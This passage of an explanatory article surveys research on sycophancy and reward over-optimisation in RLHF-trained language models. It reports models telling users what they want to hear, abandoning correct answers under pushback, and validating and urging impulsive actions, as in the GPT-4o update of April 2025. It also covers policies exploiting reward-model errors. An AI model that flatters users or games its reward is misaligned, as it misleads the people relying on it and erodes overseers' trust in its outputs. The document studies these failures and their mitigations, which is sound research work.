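Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a false belief. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it in all five assistants they tested in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time.

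"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" looked for a cause of sycophancy in the labels by having GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data using 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful or matched the user's beliefs. A simple statistical model predicted people's choices from these features with 71.3% accuracy. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen, but no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

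Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. The model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. The test was deliberately severe, since each agreeing answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Crowd workers without internet access also chose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

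Optimising for this reward model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more sycophantic in two ways. It praised work more when the user liked it, and it repeated the user's mistakes more often. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, repetition of mistakes fell. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training had contributed too.

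More recent measurements suggest that the pressure to agree is common but not universal. Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets and found that the chosen answers were only somewhat more validating than the rejected ones. The differences were often largest where agreement was appropriate.

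A small average difference can still matter, because optimisation can enlarge it. But if annotators reward agreement mainly when the user is right, a good reward model could learn to do the same instead of rewarding agreement in general.

### How much was there before preference training

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. One test counts how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects, another how often it sides with the user's stated opinion, and a third checks for excessive validation in personal advice. The table averages the scores of the three models.

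| | Pretrained | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Validates too readily | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the sycophancy was already present by the end of SFT. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest increase after SFT came during OLMo 3's RLVR stage, which used no preference labels. The model sided with the user's opinion 81.8% of the time before RLVR and 93.5% after it.

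Yang and colleagues also estimated how strongly each training dataset activated an internal direction linked to sycophancy. For every model, the four highest-scoring datasets were SFT datasets. They acknowledge that this measure is only suggestive, because activating the direction doesn't prove that a dataset made the model more sycophantic.

These results are evidence against preference labels being the main source of sycophancy, but they are weaker evidence about RLHF itself. The three models were trained with DPO or a related method, without a reward model scoring new answers. Shapira and colleagues found that an SFT model was more sycophantic after further training with PPO.

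SFT data may also contain the effects of earlier preference training. Developers often fine-tune models on answers written by existing assistants, and Gudibande and colleagues found that imitation transfers an assistant's style very effectively. If an assistant became too agreeable through RLHF, a model fine-tuned on its answers could learn the same habit.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The problem was clear by Sunday, two days after the release. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

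The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not report an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs data, so that data is a plausible but unproven cause of the sycophancy.

The standard tests had mostly looked good, and users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response. A test that measures whether people like an answer has the same weakness as a reward based on whether they like it, just as an NLI test set can share its training set's artifacts.

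The case also fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. A user who holds a false belief will probably rate a correction lower than a stranger would. Shapira and colleagues have not tested the conjecture.

### Reward over-optimisation

Besides reproducing bias in its labels, a reward model can mispredict what its labellers would choose, and reinforcement learning can exploit those errors. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which raising the reward model's score lowers the true reward.

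In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured overoptimisation using a large "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT project instead of paying for enormous numbers of human judgements. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised language models for the smaller models' scores. Those scores kept rising, while the gold model's score rose at first and then fell.

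Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one. The gold score roughly followed

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a' - b' d)$$

where the constants depend on the reward model and the method. Setting the derivative of the first formula to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. At $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence, the score is back where it started, and all the improvement has gone.

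Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons was no better than training once. A KL penalty worked much like early stopping and did not raise the gold score at a given KL distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

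Over-optimisation is harder to detect than overfitting to labelled pairs. Overfitting shows up on held-out examples from the same source, but under over-optimisation the reward model's score may keep rising even on held-out prompts, because the fault is in the scoring. Detecting over-optimisation requires fresh judgements from people or from a better reward model.

New comparisons of the policy's latest answers should also help, because they correct the reward model where it has begun to extrapolate. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model in each, would add $b\,d \ln k$ to the gold score if $a$ and $b$ stayed the same in every round.

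But more comparisons would not remove a bias that the labellers share. The gold model defines the truth in this experiment, so if it favoured long answers, longer answers would count as an improvement. Gao and colleagues note that their set-up leaves out any difference between what labellers choose and what people want. In the 65% example, unlimited data would only make the estimate of 0.62 more precise.

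### Whose preferences the model learns

InstructGPT's developers tested whether the model had learned only the tastes of the people who labelled its data. They hired a second group of labellers from the same vendors. This group produced no training data, and it chose InstructGPT's answers over GPT-3's about as often as the first group did. In the five-group test described earlier, the reward models were only about 3 percentage points less accurate at predicting the choices of labellers left out of training. Labellers in the original group agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, hardly more often than the reward models predicted their choices, so the models had little room to score higher.

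These tests are good evidence that the model did not depend on a few individuals' quirks, but they cover a narrow range of people. Ouyang and colleagues selected the original labellers with a screening test, and more than 96% of the data was in English. They describe the model as aligned with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than with human values in general.

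The labels also depended on the developers' instructions. When labellers produced the training data, the developers told them to put helpfulness first if it conflicted with other aims. For the final evaluation, they told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The reward model therefore learned the priority on helpfulness that its developers had chosen for the training data.

The same person may also judge differently at different times. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit preference data for bias caused by the rater's state. The proposal assumes that this bias can enter the reward model and grow during training.

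When groups disagree, optimisation tends to hide the disagreement. Suppose 60% of annotators always choose a formal answer and 40% always choose a casual one. A single reward model fitted to their pooled choices scores the formal answer 0.41 higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that initially wrote each answer equally often would end up writing the casual one less than 2% of the time. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* makes the related point that no single default personality could satisfy the preferences of all of ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users.

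### Changing the rewards and the labels

Singhal and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the growth in length. Each cell below gives the average number of tokens, followed by the win rate against the model trained with standard PPO.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 100 / 42% | 203 / 42% | 59 / 37% |
| Standard PPO | 230 / 50% | 257 / 50% | 94 / 50% |
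| Stronger KL penalty | 120 / 45% | 250 / 45% | 97 / 43% |
| Penalty for length | training failed | training failed | 72 / 44% |
| Comparisons balanced by length | no result | 148 / 57% | 82 / 44% |
| Extra comparisons with unrelated answers | 139 / 49% | 256 / 58% | 112 / 44% |

To balance the comparisons, the researchers removed examples until longer and shorter answers won equally often by similar margins. This worked very well on Stack Exchange, where answers became shorter than after SFT and won more often. On WebGPT, balancing removed the reward's correlation with length, but the reward model then predicted only 52.6% of choices, so before balancing it had learned little besides length. On RLCD, the reward still had a correlation of 0.62 with length.

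The last method adds comparisons that rank an answer to the question asked above an answer to a different question. It halved the correlation on WebGPT without making the reward model less accurate, and it cut answer length by 40% with almost no drop in win rate. No method worked on all three datasets. Controlling length also does not fix over-optimisation in general. For DPO-like methods, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that a length correction did not reduce it and might have made it worse.

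Sharma and colleagues reduced sycophancy in the answers a reward model selected by changing only its input. They put a request for truthful answers at the start of each conversation. Much more improvement was possible. On the hardest misconceptions, with 4,096 answers to choose from, the ordinary reward model selected a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. A perfect judge would have selected one only about 25% of the time, when no truthful answer was available.

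Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making a trait more common, which is $\beta \ln(m_1/m_0)$. In the length example this is 0.62, which equals the advantage that the annotators' preference had created. With this penalty, the trait stays as common as it was in the starting model. The penalty needs a reliable detector, and a policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty in training, though they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar one reduced sycophancy in best-of-$n$ sampling.

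Recruiting more varied annotators helps when groups have opposite biases. Suppose one group chooses formal answers 80% of the time and another chooses them 20% of the time. If the first group supplies 70% of the labels, formal answers win 62% of comparisons, and with $\beta = 0.1$ a policy that initially gave formal answers half the time would give them 99% of the time after training. If the groups supply equal numbers of labels, the preference disappears from the reward. But if both groups prefer long answers, changing the mix doesn't remove that preference.

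Asking more people about each comparison can strengthen a bias they share. If each of five annotators independently chooses the longer answer 65% of the time, the majority chooses it 76% of the time. Majority voting reduces random mistakes, so it helps only where most annotators are right.

### When RLHF weakens a bias

A habit can be common in the answers people write even if they prefer answers without it when they compare. Suppose the SFT model has learned a habit from its demonstrations and shows it in 65% of its answers. The table gives the share of answers that show the habit after RLHF reaches its optimum, assuming the answers differ only in that habit.

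| How often annotators choose the answer with the habit | After RLHF, β = 1 | After RLHF, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 78% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 65% | 65% |
| 40% | 55% | 3% |

RLHF weakens a habit learned in SFT if annotators choose against it more often than for it, and strengthens it if they choose for it more often. If they are indifferent, the habit stays as it was after SFT. The size of the change depends on the strength of optimisation.

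Shapira and colleagues tested this prediction for sycophancy. They divided questions by whether the reward model gave a higher average score to answers that agreed with the user or to answers that corrected the user. They then used best-of-$n$ sampling from an SFT model, which tests the effect of the reward without the complications of PPO. As $n$ grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing answers scored higher and fell on those where correcting answers did.

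RLHF should therefore work best against faults that annotators notice and dislike, such as an insult or an answer that ignores the question. It is more likely to strengthen traits they enjoy or errors they can't detect. InstructGPT, which was trained with both SFT and RLHF, produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. One possible reason is that annotators can see an insult in a single answer, whereas a stereotype may show only across many answers that each look acceptable.

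The same team of contractors wrote InstructGPT's demonstrations and judged its comparisons. RLHF could correct careless flaws in their demonstrations if they rejected those flaws when comparing answers. But if they also liked one of their own habits in the answers they compared, both stages would have reinforced it.
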